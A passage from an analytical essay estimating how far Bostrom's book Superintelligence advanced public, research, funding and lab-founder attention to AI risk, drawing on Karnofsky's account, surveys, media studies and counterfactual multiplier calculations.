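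Karnofsky's case can't show why the book got a better reception than MIRI had. The book differed from MIRI's writing in its author, publisher, clarity and length, and it came out at a better time. Karnofsky mentions the growing excitement about deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, and about reinforcement learning. Both made him less confident in his idea of a safe tool. He had thought people could see how an AI reached its answers, but these methods made that extremely hard, and reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He also thought MIRI had become better run, and he had grown more sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, whose members had long worried about AI.

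Some of what influenced Karnofsky would have been available without the book. Russell had explained his concern to GiveWell in February 2014, although Karnofsky points to the comment Russell wrote for Edge that November. The conference would probably have taken place anyway, and Karnofsky was already leaning toward action in June. The book probably made him act sooner and with more confidence, but he seems unlikely to have remained a sceptic for long without it.

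Karnofsky's change of mind mattered because of the money he could direct. By early 2015 he believed the risk was real, but he worried that the book's reception and Musk's gift had attracted so much attention that the field no longer needed his help. Open Philanthropy spent much of the year checking whether it did. It helped to fund FLI's grants programme and hired Daniel Dewey to survey the field, and in 2016 Karnofsky called AI risk an outstanding opportunity for donors. Between 2015 and late 2020, Open Philanthropy committed $114.8 million to work on AI risk, more than eleven times what Musk had pledged. Karnofsky described his change of mind, on AI and on effective altruism, as a major factor in its decision to take up the cause. If the book brought that decision forward by even a year, this may have been its largest financial effect, though most of the money came after 2016.

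### How it looked from inside AI research

Karnofsky was judging AI researchers' reaction largely from outside their field. *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a less favorable reaction from within it. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, was in Phoenix in early 2016 when Bostrom spoke at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He called Bostrom the conference's most controversial speaker in recent memory. Afterwards some researchers complained on social media that speaking there gave Bostrom credibility he didn't deserve. Others urged open-mindedness but, as far as Conitzer saw, didn't endorse Bostrom's ideas. He assumed that most of the field shrugged and went back to work.

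On a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, got a laugh by saying the talk had been blissfully free of data, though he admitted that the subject made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, the association's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by thinking only about how somebody might abuse it.

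Conitzer attributed this coolness to the field's history. Early AI researchers had promised far more than they delivered, and they lost funding and respect as a result. Their successors won back some of both by working on narrow problems and avoiding anything that sounded like hype. He also thought that researchers had grown used to seeing programs master a supposedly hard task, such as chess, and concluding that the real difficulty lay elsewhere.

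His explanation supports Karnofsky's conclusion that the experts' silence had never meant much. But it also shows how little the book had done by itself to persuade them 18 months after it came out. Conitzer had a grant from Musk's gift to FLI to study how machines could make ethical decisions. He wrote that it still wasn't clear to AI researchers how to work usefully on superintelligence. Musk's money seems to have made more difference than the argument to him and to many of the researchers who applied for it.

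### Bill Gates and Sam Altman

Gates is the third of the famous men who, according to Scientific American, were responding to an initiative of Tegmark's, but his own comments suggest Musk's influence instead. On 28 January 2015 he answered questions on Reddit, as Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported the same day. A user asked how much of a threat superintelligence would pose. In a reply that didn't mention the book, Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, he added that he agreed with Musk and some others, and didn't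 understand why some people were not concerned.

Gates named the book two months later at the Boao Forum, a business and political conference in China, where Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewed him and Musk. China Daily (2015) carried his remarks on 29 March. Gates said that his view of the danger was no different from Musk's and that he would "highly recommend" the book, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015). On 1 June 2016 he recommended it again at a technology conference, along with Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*, an introduction to machine learning. Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read* presented both as summer reading for people who wanted to catch up on AI.

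Gates may have read the book before he answered the question on Reddit, and years later he listed it among three books that had shaped his thinking about AI, so it may well have helped persuade him. But in January 2015 he explained his concern by agreeing with Musk, who had himself recommended the book. Gates would probably have said much the same that January even if he had never read it. By March he could also refer an audience to the book for the argument.

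Sam Altman recommended the book early in 2015, some months before he wrote to Musk about starting an AI laboratory. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he repeated the argument that a superhuman machine needn't be evil to kill everyone, and compared its indifference to ours toward the bacteria we wash off our hands. He added in brackets that Bostrom's "excellent book" was "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

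The phrase implies that Altman had read other things on the topic, and in a teasing 2023 post he credited Yudkowsky rather than Bostrom. Still, as a start-up investor writing for other investors and founders in 2015, he had good reason to recommend a book from Oxford University Press over a decade of blog posts, whichever had influenced him more.

### The survey of 2020

Karnofsky, Gates and Altman had unusual power and may not be typical of the book's readers. Open Philanthropy later surveyed a larger group of people who were working on risks to humanity's long-term future or considering it. Many worked on AI risk, and others on engineered diseases or on recruiting more people. To find them, it asked advisers to recommend people with especially promising careers who had come to notice since mid-2017. It invited 242 people and offered each $200, and 217 (about 90%) completed a questionnaire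 that probably took around three hours.

The questionnaire first asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do in the world, then asked them to rate 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places. Open Philanthropy gave each influence 1 point for every respondent it had slightly helped, 3 for every one it had helped and 10 for every one it had helped a lot, and subtracted the same amounts for hindering them. Slightly helping ten people therefore counted as much as helping one person a lot. Open Philanthropy also gave more weight to respondents whose careers it thought more valuable, based on what it admitted were rough guesses.

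*Introduction & Takeaways*, by Eli Rose, who ran the survey, lists Bostrom's works, Yudkowsky's works and the philosopher Peter Singer's works each in the top group of influences, along with FHI, the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups. Rose concluded that a single author could matter as much to these people as a whole organisation. But no influence received more than 10% of the points. Organisations received 60–70% of the reported impact, and books, blog posts and other writing only 20–30%.

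Few respondents discovered these ideas through Bostrom. Rose read their accounts of how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, including Bostrom's work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy reported that the most common route was a friend, partner or relative, at about a quarter of respondents. About 4% came through a class at school or university. Even fewer came through Bostrom's work, which surprised Rose.

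Some people met Bostrom's argument second-hand, and so owed something to the book even if they never opened it. Several respondents mentioned a post about superintelligence on the blog *Wait But Why*, in which Tim Urban drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil. *The AI Revolution*, an Effective Altruism Forum post linking to it, reported that the first half had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second half appeared. The person who posted the link expected Urban's piece to become the standard popular introduction to AI risk for the next few years, with *Superintelligence* as its book-length counterpart.

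Bostrom's works therefore seem to have mattered more for deepening people's interest than for starting it. But the survey has several limits as evidence about the book:

- Respondents rated everything Bostrom had written together, including papers that would exist without the book.
- Half of them first met these ideas in 2015 or later, when the book was already out, so the survey can't compare recruitment before and after it.
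- It largely missed people who had joined years earlier, many of whom had come through Yudkowsky's blog posts, so it probably understates Yudkowsky's influence relative to Bostrom's.
- It covered almost nobody who had read the book and rejected it, or who had become worried and done something else with their life.

Self-reports like these also depend on how the question is asked. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth named one influence when answering freely but preferred a different one after seeing the list. And a high rating doesn't show whether something else would have had the same effect. Yudkowsky's works scored about as well as Bostrom's, so many of these people might have taken the same path without the book, perhaps a little later. However, respondents more often reacted negatively to organisations and writing associated with LessWrong and its ideas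 about rationality, so Bostrom may have kept some people interested whom that community would have put off.

### Oxford's case for the book

The largest claims for the book come from Bostrom's employer, the University of Oxford. British universities periodically submit case studies of their research's effects outside academia to an assessment that helps decide their public funding. *AI*, the Oxford philosophers' submission in 2021, states that the book had sold over 250,000 copies, appeared in 31 languages and reached over 7 million people. Oxford had a strong incentive to present the numbers favourably, though publishers can check sales and translations fairly easily.

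The audience of 7 million that Oxford credited to the book seems to consist of views of one short talk. The submission also reports that Bostrom's TED talk of March 2015 had over 4.8 million views on TED's own site and over 2.2 million on YouTube by October 2020, which add up to 7 million. One person can watch a talk several times, and most viewers probably never read the book. Bostrom had given talks on such subjects for years, but TED might not have invited him to give this one if he hadn't written a bestseller.

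Oxford has weaker evidence that the book changed minds than that people bought it. The university refers to dozens of people who said publicly that it had changed their minds, including one who wanted to change fields to work on the control problem. That is few compared with a quarter of a million copies sold, though most readers whose minds change never announce it online.

The claims about policy mostly concern Bostrom's colleagues rather than his book. Oxford cites Owen Cotton-Barratt's evidence to a House of Commons committee in 2016 and Bostrom's to a House of Lords committee in October 2017. The Lords committee recommended more money for doctoral places in AI, which does not suggest that its members feared the technology. It also wanted applicants for research grants to show that they understood how people might misuse their work. FHI could have given this evidence without the book,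 although its director's fame probably made committees more likely to ask for it.

Oxford's most substantial claim is that Open Philanthropy's spending was part of the book's impact. Karnofsky's account partly supports this. But an Open Philanthropy officer also told Oxford that Bostrom's earlier work on "astronomical waste" had been important to the organisation early on. That work argued that preventing extinction matters far more than hastening progress, because the future could contain so many people. Karnofsky had heard a version of this argument by about 2007. Some of the spending that Oxford attributes to the book was therefore due to Bostrom's earlier papers and the people who passed them on.

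### A critic who blamed the book

Oren Etzioni, unlike Oxford, had no reason to exaggerate the book's importance. On 20 September 2016 he published an article in MIT Technology Review arguing that experts did not consider superintelligence a threat. He had asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought it would arrive, using a definition based on Bostrom's. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

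The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had blamed Bostrom for the news coverage of long-term risks while ignoring why the book had made such an impact. They attributed that impact to its clear explanation of why a superintelligent machine might do enormous harm and why people should start work well in advance. Neither point requires superintelligence to be close. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's survey and was astonished to be counted among the unworried. They noted that 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually, and that Etzioni hadn't asked whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked the most cited AI researchers that question, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

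On 2 November Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still disagreed with much of the argument but accepted that the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied.

Etzioni, a leading sceptic, still chose the book as his target more than two years after it came out and six months after AlphaGo's victory. That is good evidence of the book's reach, because he had no wish to praise it. It is weaker evidence that the book caused the worry, because critics, like supporters, look for the fullest and best-known statement of a view. Without the book, Etzioni might have written much the same article against Musk, Hawking or Russell, though they would have been less convenient targets.

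### Old ideas in respectable form

Other critics thought the book contained few new concepts. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI and had organised a conference with Bostrom in 2012, reviewed it at length in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He thought Yudkowsky had already stated all of its big ideas. He also thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky exaggerated, often treating an argument that disaster was possible as if it showed disaster was likely.

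Yet Goertzel's complaint helps to explain the book's success. In his description, Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts who wanted to belong to an exclusive club, while Bostrom presented closely related ideas to the "sober, buttoned-down grown-up world", making themes that would normally have seemed like science fiction hard to dismiss. Khatchadourian (2015) similarly judged, in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, that the book was not meant to be deeply original and that its contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life. Bostrom told the magazine that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away for fear of being mistaken for them.

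Khatchadourian observed that by 2015 people such as Martin Rees and Max Tegmark, who had founded their institutes before Bostrom's book appeared, were also adding to the respectability of its ideas. In the same profile, he reported that the book had helped to polarise the debate, and that researchers who merely thought the questions worth studying found it difficult to say so in public without seeming to take a side.

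Bostrom's respectability mattered less to the wider public than other people's fame. Goertzel noticed a change in how people reacted when he told them he was building general AI. They were now as likely to ask whether Google had already done it as to say it was impossible for now, and they were fairly likely to ask next whether Stephen Hawking was worried that it would kill everybody. The people who asked about Hawking had apparently not heard of Bostrom. Goertzel attributed the change mainly to visible progress in AI, and thought the book might have helped alarm Gates, Musk and Hawking.

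The book probably made the most difference to donors, academics and executives who could follow a long argument but, unlike Yudkowsky's followers, wouldn't have accepted it from a blog. It persuaded some of them, but Karnofsky, who explained himself most fully, already knew the argument and needed to see that serious people could find no good answer to it.

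## How much earlier and how much larger the book made mainstream attention

Many writers credit *Superintelligence* with making AI risk a public subject, but they rarely say how much of the attention would have come anyway. According to Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), it did more than any other book on the topic to move worries about AI from "silly" to "serious". That could be true even if Musk alone did more than all the books together. The encyclopedia article *AI safety* goes further, stating that Bostrom's argument prompted Musk, Gates and Hawking to speak out. If that means the book, it is wrong about Hawking, who signed his article in April 2014, and about Musk's first television warning in June, because both came before the book. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) reverses the order, describing Bostrom's scenarios as "echoing Hawking and Musk",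 though Bostrom had published most of them by 2003.

None of these claims includes a number. A few researchers have counted tweets, newspaper articles and academic papers, and these counts at least show when attention grew.

### Twitter and the press

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. They used the theory of social amplification of risk, which holds that fear of a danger depends on how people and the media spread news of it as well as on the harm it does. They found that the public mostly saw AI's risks as existential, and that this view became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. No disaster had prompted it, and they attribute it to experts who took public positions.

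If the rise began during that quarter, it fits Musk's "demon" remark in October and Hawking's BBC interview in December. If it began just afterwards, it fits the Puerto Rico open letter, Musk's gift and Gates's comments on Reddit. The sale of DeepMind and the Hawking article look too early to have caused it by themselves, and AlphaGo's match was more than a year too late. When the quarter began, the book had been on sale for three months in Britain and one in America, so it could have contributed, but the rise doesn't closely follow its publication. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, a 2019 paper with a chronology of these events, credits the April Hawking article with attracting much attention to AI risk, though the rise on Twitter evidently came later.

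Tweets are a poor measure of a long book's influence, though. A famous person's one-line warning is easy to repeat on Twitter, while someone who reads Bostrom and then changes career may never tweet about it.

Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, studied the same period through the press. The paper gives a chronology of public warnings from 2014 to 2018 and of the traces they left in government policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the people who gave these warnings "expanding experts", because they were undoubted experts, but in other fields, and finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. A later talk by Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, singles out Hawking and Musk for popularising doomsday scenarios and influencing policy discussion.

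Galanos disputes the expertise of people whom Neri and Cozman would probably count as experts, but all three researchers think a few prominent speakers drove the attention. Stuart Russell fits Galanos's argument poorly, because nobody could dispute his expertise in AI. He was also much less famous than Hawking. A warning can appear in a policy document without changing the policy, as in the White House report of 2016.

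### Thirty years of the New York Times

The longest record comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). They collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million, and picked out the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph and marked how relevant it was to AI, how optimistic it was, and which hopes and fears it expressed, from a list that included the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI.

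The share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, almost five years before the book. Fast and Horvitz aren't sure why, but they point out that neural networks had begun to do well at language and perception, and that the newspaper had just run a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers on the long-term future of their field. (Horvitz had helped chair it.) An article from that year described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to humans losing control. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

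Fast and Horvitz also found that the share of AI articles mentioning a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. Because this is a share, the overall growth in AI coverage can't explain the increase. But the workers marked only 231 mentions of the fear in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year on average.

Some of those 231 mentions are probably mistakes. Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if at least one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on a different theme, military uses of AI, 81% of the marked paragraphs expressed the concern. If the same rate held for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 would be false. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

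To see whether the newspaper reflected wider public opinion, they trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The fear of losing control followed much the same course on Reddit as in the newspaper. This is weaker confirmation than two independent sources would give, because Reddit users and newspaper reporters read each other's writing.

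The study partly supports the book's defenders, since it found that the fear became more common in recent years. But the rise in AI coverage began well before the book, and the 2015 article that Fast and Horvitz quote to illustrate the fear names Musk and Hawking.

### Academic papers

Scholarly writing shows no jump in 2014. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of AI safety* gives yearly counts of Google Scholar results for phrases about the subject, and Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* does the same for Bostrom's institute.

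| Year | Results for "artificial intelligence safety" | Mentions of the Future of Humanity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 20,500 | 50 |
| 2012 | 26,000 | 75 |
| 2014 | 29,800 | 113 |
| 2016 | 34,600 | 177 |
| 2018 | 47,300 | 315 |

The first column is a very rough guide, because the search must be picking up papers that merely contain the words. It finds 683 works from 1980, when hardly anyone was writing about AI safety in today's sense. The second column has fewer irrelevant matches. Mentions of the institute rose by about half from 2010 to 2012, by about half again from 2012 to 2014, and by 57% from 2014 to 2016. They grew much faster from 2016 to 2018. Academic papers take a year or more to appear, so some of the later growth may be a delayed effect of the book, but by then AlphaGo, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy's grants could also explain it.

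Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, did find a marked increase in research from 2015. They searched three databases for papers on eleven topics, adjusting the searches until about 90% of the results were relevant. Work on making AI decisions understandable to people grew the most, and they thought near-term uses in areas such as medicine and transport were driving most of the growing topics. Value alignment, Russell's and Bostrom's main concern, was growing suddenly "from relative obscurity" but remained one of the smaller topics. The increase since 2015 therefore can't all be attributed to *Superintelligence*, since it includes many papers about medical software.

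### Why timing cannot settle the cause

Even a perfect record of media attention wouldn't show what caused it, because several things happened together. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a World Economic Forum article, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, by attributing the media buzz to recent comments by Musk and Hawking and to Bostrom's new book. He listed the book third, though he had good reason to promote it. By May 2015 Krakovna (2015), in *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, was complaining that the media focused relentlessly on Musk, Hawking and Gates. She didn't list Bostrom. But Musk and Gates had both recommended the book, so some of the attention they received may have been due to it.

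The same warning can also be received very differently at different times. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, although Leike was more senior. Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had since turned against data centres and were ready to hear bad news about AI.

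His other explanation is the "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can start from something trivial, such as which accounts happen to share a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

If a cascade like this happened in late 2014, there may be no clear answer to which warning caused the attention. AI had been improving for several years, the DeepMind sale and the Hawking article had made the subject familiar, and almost anyone famous enough might have started the cascade. The book may have helped prepare the audience or benefited from one that was already prepared, and a chart of attention over time would look the same either way.

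### The cases side by side

The better evidence comes from the separate histories of the people involved. The last column of the table is a judgement in every row.

| Case | Date | Main audience | Independence | Likely fate without the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's writing | 2000 onward | Programmers and a few donors | Of the book; only partly of Bostrom | Unchanged, and still slow to spread |
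| Sale of DeepMind | January 2014 | Newspaper readers | Of the book and largely of Bostrom | Unchanged |
| Russell's campaign | 2013 onward | AI researchers | Of the book; only partly of Bostrom | The same argument with less money behind it |
| Hawking article | April–May 2014 | Newspaper readers | Of the book; probably not of Bostrom | Unchanged |
| Musk's warnings | June 2014 onward | The general public | His concern, of the book; of Bostrom, unclear | Fewer warnings |
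| Hawking on the BBC | December 2014 | The general public | Of the book; of Bostrom, unclear | The same words, perhaps with smaller headlines |
| Puerto Rico conference | January 2015 | AI researchers | Mostly of the book; not of Bostrom | A similar meeting |
| Musk's $10 million | January 2015 | AI researchers | Of neither | Later, smaller or never |
| Open Philanthropy's funding | 2015 onward | Researchers and institutes | Of neither | Later |
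| Founding of OpenAI | December 2015 | Engineers and investors | Largely of the book; of Bostrom, unclear | Much the same |
| AlphaGo's match | March 2016 | The general public | Of the book and Bostrom | The same match, with a slightly less familiar warning attached |

Only the two rows about money depend heavily on the book. But the book may have mattered more than this suggests, because none of the nine causes is fully independent of the circle around Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their donors. The same few people, above all Tallinn, Russell and Musk, were involved repeatedly. Even Martin Rees, once rather scornful of people who expected a singularity, wrote an endorsement of the book for the Future of Humanity Institute to publish, suggesting that readers inclined to dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction might think again.

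Independent sources of concern about AI risk were rare enough for MIRI to remark on one. According to Rice and Naik, MIRI noted in 2013 that the legal scholar Richard Posner had written about the danger in 2004, apparently independently of "the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition that dominates the topic today".

If six channels each had an even chance of making AI risk famous by 2016, and they were independent, the chance that all six would fail would be ½⁶, or 1 in 64. If they really formed two independent groups, and all the channels in a group succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 1 in 4. Counting each channel separately therefore greatly understates the chance that AI risk would not have become famous by 2016 without the book.

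Progress in deep learning also connected the cases. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. After that, Google wanted to buy DeepMind, Russell saw less reason to put the question off, and AlphaGo became possible. This link affects the estimate differently, because deep learning would have advanced whether or not Bostrom wrote a book, making all the other channels more likely to draw attention to AI risk. Because the alarms of 2014 shared this cause, they are weaker as independent evidence of the danger, but it is more likely that somebody would have raised one without the book.

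### The multiplier and the advance

Let A(t) be the actual attention at date t and B(t) the baseline, the attention there would have been without the book. Two numbers then describe the book's effect:

- The multiplier is M(t) = A(t) / B(t).
- The advance is the extra time d that the baseline needs to catch up, so that B(t + d) = A(t).

If the baseline grows by a steady proportion g each year, the two are related by d = ln M / ln(1 + g), so the same increase in attention amounts to a shorter head start when the baseline grows faster. Suppose the book made attention 50% larger, so M is 1.5. If the baseline was doubling every year, it would have reached that level without the book in about seven months. If it was growing by only 20% a year, roughly the rate at which responses to LessWrong's survey grew, it would have taken more than two years.

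Real attention grows unevenly. It jumps when Hawking gives an interview, then falls back. A single large event can also suddenly raise the no-book baseline above the actual level of an earlier date, and AlphaGo's match may have done this for public attention.

### A worked estimate for late 2014

Every number that follows is a judgement. The middle estimate attributes 35% of the general public's attention to AI risk in the last three months of 2014 to Musk, 30% to Hawking, 10% to the book itself, and 25% to everything else, including Russell, the debate on Edge, films, and articles about progress in AI.

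Ten points may seem low for a bestseller, but in the last quarter of 2014 the book got far less coverage than Musk's "demon" remark. The University of Oxford, which wanted to show how widely the book had been noticed, dated four of its prominent media appearances: an Economist article in August 2014, Bostrom's TED talk in March 2015, a BBC interview that September and the New Yorker profile in November. None was in that quarter, though the book surely had other coverage then.

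Each part then needs a chance of occurring without the book. For somebody who would have spoken anyway but less often, the chance can stand for the proportion that would have remained. Musk gets 70%, because he was already giving warnings in June but might have given fewer. Hawking gets 90%, since his interview had nothing to do with the book. The book gets zero. The rest gets 80%, which allows for some articles and debates that the book provoked. The baseline is then:

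B = (35 × 0.7) + (30 × 0.9) + (10 × 0) + (25 × 0.8) = 71.5

The multiplier is 100 / 71.5, or 1.4. On these figures, the book made public attention about 40% larger than it would have been.

Two other sets of inputs show how much the answer could reasonably vary. In the first, I assume that Musk and Hawking would have spoken out regardless of what Bostrom did. In the second, I assume that Musk attracted the most attention and that the book was the main reason he became a campaigner.

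| | Other causes dominate | Middle | The book dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 30 × 0.9 = 27 | 35 × 0.7 = 24.5 | 45 × 0.4 = 18 |
| Hawking | 35 × 0.95 = 33.25 | 30 × 0.9 = 27 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |
| The book itself | 5 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 | 15 × 0 = 0 |
| Everything else | 30 × 0.95 = 28.5 | 25 × 0.8 = 20 | 20 × 0.6 = 12 |
| Baseline | 88.75 | 71.5 | 46 |
| Multiplier | 1.13 | 1.40 | 2.17 |
| Advance if the baseline doubles yearly | 2 months | 6 months | 13 months |
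| Advance if it grows 25% a year | 6 months | 18 months | 42 months |

The estimate of the book's effect on public attention depends largely on Musk's motives in the autumn of 2014, which matter more than any other assumption. The middle estimate gives a 70% chance that he would have said the same things without the book. Lowering that to 40%, with the other assumptions unchanged, raises the multiplier from 1.4 to 1.64, while raising it to 100% reduces the multiplier to 1.22. Doubling the book's own share to 20 points, at the expense of "everything else", gives 1.57.

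AlphaGo's match took place about 15 months after December 2014, which limits how much earlier the book could have brought mainstream attention. If the match was enough to lift the baseline to its late-2014 level, the estimates of 18 and 42 months are too high. This limit is least certain in the last column, where Musk would mostly have stayed quiet and viewers would have had fewer warnings to remember.

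The model has faults that don't obviously cancel out. It averages over quite different worlds. In the middle column, the baseline is 82 if Musk speaks and 47 if he doesn't, and the average of the two multipliers, weighted by their chances, is about 1.5 rather than 1.4. The model also adds up the channels as if they didn't affect one another. Reporters gave Hawking's warning more space because Musk had just given his, so without Musk's warning, Hawking's would have reached fewer people. This interaction would make the book's effect larger than the table shows. But editors with a gap to fill would have found another story about AI, and perhaps another worried scientist, which would make the effect smaller.

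### When either cause would have been enough

The book could have contributed to mainstream attention even if the multiplier is near 1. Suppose a newspaper editor will run a long article on AI risk if any well-known person agrees to be interviewed, and both Musk and Bostrom, whose book has just come out, agree. The article would still run if only one of them had agreed, but not if both had declined.

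The reporter spoke to both men and the article draws on both, so it would be absurd to conclude that neither had any effect. Yet measuring each man's effect by removing him alone gives that result. One way to share the credit is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when added. Whichever man is added first is enough to get the article published and the second adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

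Conversely, two causes can each get full credit for the same result. Musk's $10 million gift in January 2015 probably needed both the book, which turned his attention to research on control, and the Future of Life Institute, which had a plan for spending the money. If he would not have given the money without both, the book and the institute could each be credited with the full $10 million, for a total of $20 million. Similarly, Oxford can count Open Philanthropy's spending as the book's impact, while MIRI, Russell and the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference could make similar claims about the same grants.

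The multiplier and the advance measure only what removing the book would change, which is the right comparison for the baseline. They will seem to give Bostrom too little credit where other people were ready to do the same job, such as drawing the public's attention. They give him more than his share of the credit where the book was one of several necessary causes.

### Four audiences

The book's effect differed a great deal from one audience to another. These ranges are judgements, and each depends heavily on one assumption.

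| Audience | Multiplier | Advance | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1.1 to 2.2 at the end of 2014 | 2 to 15 months | Musk and Hawking would have kept giving warnings |
| AI researchers | 1.2 to 2 at the end of 2015 | 6 to 18 months | Grants did more than the argument to draw them in |
| Funders | 1.6 to 3.3 in 2015 | 1 to 3 years | Musk would probably not have given so much so soon |
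| Founders of AI laboratories | 1 to 1.2 at the end of 2015 | 0 to 6 months | Rivalry with Google was enough to start OpenAI |

The book's multiplier on public attention must have shrunk quickly. By the end of 2016, after AlphaGo and two more years of remarks by Musk, it was probably between 1 and 1.2. The book may have had a more lasting effect on what interested people found when they looked further. Without it, they would have had to make do with Yudkowsky's blog posts and Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

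AI researchers mostly resisted the book. *Diary of a Doomer* recalls colleagues dismissing it as "philosophy", but also credits it with starting the conversation. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) describes the Puerto Rico conference as a landmark in the field's efforts to make AI safe and beneficial. The conference would probably have taken place without the book, but the funding that followed probably would not have. The upper limit of 18 months on how much earlier the book brought mainstream attention comes from the middle of 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out and a leading machine learning conference held its first workshop on the subject. Both grew out of work within machine learning and would likely have happened without Bostrom. Even then, according to *Diary of a Doomer*, other researchers listened politely, said they didn't really worry about it and went back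 to talking about computer vision, so a larger audience of this kind mattered little.

Funding for work on AI risk was small enough in 2015 that the book's effect on it can be roughly estimated. Suppose donors would have given $3 million that year without Musk's gift. MIRI alone was running on about $1 million a year, so this leaves $2 million for everyone else. Counting all of Musk's $10 million pledge in the year he made it, the total was $13 million. If there was a 25% chance that he would have made the same pledge by then without the book, the expected total without the book is 3 + (0.25 × 10), or $5.5 million, and the actual total was about 2.4 times as large. A 10% chance gives 3.3 times, and a 50% chance gives 1.6.

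The advance depends on when somebody else would have brought the total up to $13 million. Open Philanthropy, the obvious candidate, gave about $5.5 million for Russell's centre in 2016 and, according to Rice and Naik, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. If it had made these grants on the same timetable without the book, funding would have reached that total one or two years later than it did. But Karnofsky said the book's reception had done more than anything else to change his mind, so the grants might have come another year later, making the advance three years. This is the largest of the four advances, and it mattered more than the others because researchers who get a grant in 2015 can train the students who apply for one in 2018.

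The book did least to raise concern among the founders of AI laboratories. Legg and Musk were worried well before it came out, and although Altman admired it, his 2015 proposal to Musk was a way to beat Google. A multiplier is also a crude measure for so small a group. A multiplier of 1.2 would mean that one in six of the founders who took the danger seriously did so because of the book, and that founder might be Altman.
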